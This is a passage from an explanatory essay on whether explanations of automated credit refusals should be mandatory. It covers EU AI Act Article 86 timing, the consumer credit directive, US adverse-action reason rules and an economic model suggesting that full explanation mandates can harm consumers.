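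It is not entirely clear when Article 86 takes effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that an amending regulation kept the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026, except for certain provisions. The amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes this partly to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

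Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended dates, does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. On that wording, the Article 86 right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027.

Consumer lenders face a more specific rule. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2023), a directive that member states were to apply from 20 November 2026 lets consumers ask for human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. Guillem Izquierdo explains in *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing* that they can obtain a clear explanation, give their view and request a review. This links the explanation to a way of contesting the decision. EU law may change again,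 since Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act* that a proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August 2026.

In the US, lenders must give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal, or tell them how to get these reasons. They cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, stated in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender cannot excuse itself by arguing that its algorithm is too complicated to understand, and that a lender using an approximate explanation must be able to check its accuracy. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, as NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) records, but this did not change the underlying statute or regulation.

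These US reasons can be very brief. A notice may state "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, according to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. CFPB guidance advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The applicant with the mistyped balance might therefore receive a lawful notice that named her account balance but not the $4,000 figure, so she could not easily see the mistake.

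### Should explanations be compulsory if few people read them?

An explanation can protect people who never open it, provided that somebody does. Suppose a faulty system ignores savings and wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants. Each has only a 1-in-200 chance of reading the explanation, spotting the fault and complaining. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 - 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

If the lender or a regulator investigates that complaint properly, it can correct all 1,000 decisions. Low use of explanations is a bigger problem when a mistake affects one person. Only the applicant knows that her balance was $14,000, so a compulsory explanation doesn't help her unless she reads it.

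Advocates and regulators can also read explanations on other people's behalf. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from an association of European consumer groups, recommends that people first get an explanation and then use it to complain to a regulator. BEUC wants organisations to provide explanations without being asked. It also expects a duty to explain to discourage discrimination, because companies would have to disclose criteria they could otherwise hide. US legislators hoped for the same effect when they required lenders to give reasons. The effect is plausible, but BEUC gives no data on its size.

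Information avoidance strengthens the case for requiring explanations. Like Chan's participants, a lender that profits from a biased model may prefer not to know about the bias, so voluntary explanations may be missing where people most need them.

Opening rates also don't measure how much people value being able to see an explanation, even if they never open it. The lender's study could measure this by offering some participants a dollar, before the decision, to give up access to the checklist. If many refused but few of them later opened it, they must have valued having the option.

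Lui, Lamb and Durodola (2025), in *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, argue for a right in British law on different grounds. They argue that applicants cannot properly consent to an automated assessment they do not understand, so they need an explanation afterwards to complete their consent. They also report that the public wants this right for refused credit applications. This is a stated preference, so it is better evidence that people support the right than of how many would use it.

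However, a duty to explain can produce notices that comply with the law but give people little information, like the generic advertising notices on YouTube. Explanations can also do harm, as the exact rule did in the FCA experiment. Regulators might protect people better by testing a system's results. Peter Norvig, a former research director at Google, has argued that humans are also bad at explaining their decisions, and that watching an AI system's outputs over time is a better way to judge it. A regulator could detect many biased models this way, but the applicant would not learn from outcome statistics that her own balance was wrong.

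Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, make an economic argument against requiring full explanations. In their model, two firms sell a product that relies on AI, such as loans. Leaving out a constant, a customer's benefit from buying is

benefit = (θ × quality) - price - t × (1 - ξ) × distance

Here θ is how much the customer cares about quality, and ξ is how complete the explanations are, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Distance measures how badly the firm's kind of explanation suits the customer, and t is how much worse off a complete mismatch makes her. Each firm chooses its quality, which costs money, and then its price.

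Incomplete explanations let the firms differ from each other, and customers will pay a little more to stay with the firm whose explanations suit them better. As explanations become more complete, this difference shrinks and the firms compete harder on price. If both firms explain fully and offer the same quality, customers have no reason to pay more for either.

Suppose a complete mismatch costs a customer $100, and each of two firms spends $1 on quality for every customer in the market. If explanations are 95% complete, each firm can charge $5 more than it costs to serve a customer. Each serves half of the market, so it earns $2.50 per customer in the market and keeps $1.50 after paying for quality. If explanations are 100% complete, competition reduces the $5 to zero, so both firms lose money and leave, and customers have nobody to buy from.

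Lower prices are good for customers, so in this example the harm comes entirely from both firms leaving. In reality, one firm might stay and raise its prices, which would hurt customers but not end lending. The losses also start only when explanations are more than 98% complete. The model is therefore an argument against requiring full explanations, but not against requiring partial ones. Mohammadi and colleagues find that requiring a well-chosen level of explanation generally leaves society at least as well off as making that level optional.

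The result assumes that explanations cost the firms nothing and don't reduce accuracy, and that customers always prefer more of them. It also assumes that customers compare firms partly by their explanations and that everyone buys from one of the two. These assumptions fit refused applicants badly, because most see an explanation only after they have chosen a lender, and some can't get a loan from anyone. The model also measures an explanation's value only by how well it suits customers, so it leaves out the benefits of correcting mistakes and exposing discrimination.

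Critics also can't easily combine this model with the objection that few people read explanations. If people care little about explanations, t is small, and the model predicts that firms compete mainly on quality and that even full explanations do no harm. It also predicts that firms would explain voluntarily, so a legal duty would add nothing. The Austrian case is a counterexample to this last prediction, since the customer had to go to court to get an explanation.

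The arguments for compulsory explanations are strongest for serious decisions such as loan refusals, where a mistake is harmful and somebody can correct it, and much weaker for film recommendations. For loans, regulators could require lenders to send accurate reasons automatically, include the data behind them and give auditors access to the model. They could also ask lenders to show, in a study like the one above, that people who were wrongly refused can find the mistake. Small lenders could not afford to recruit 4,200 people, but they could use a notice that a regulator or trade association had already tested.
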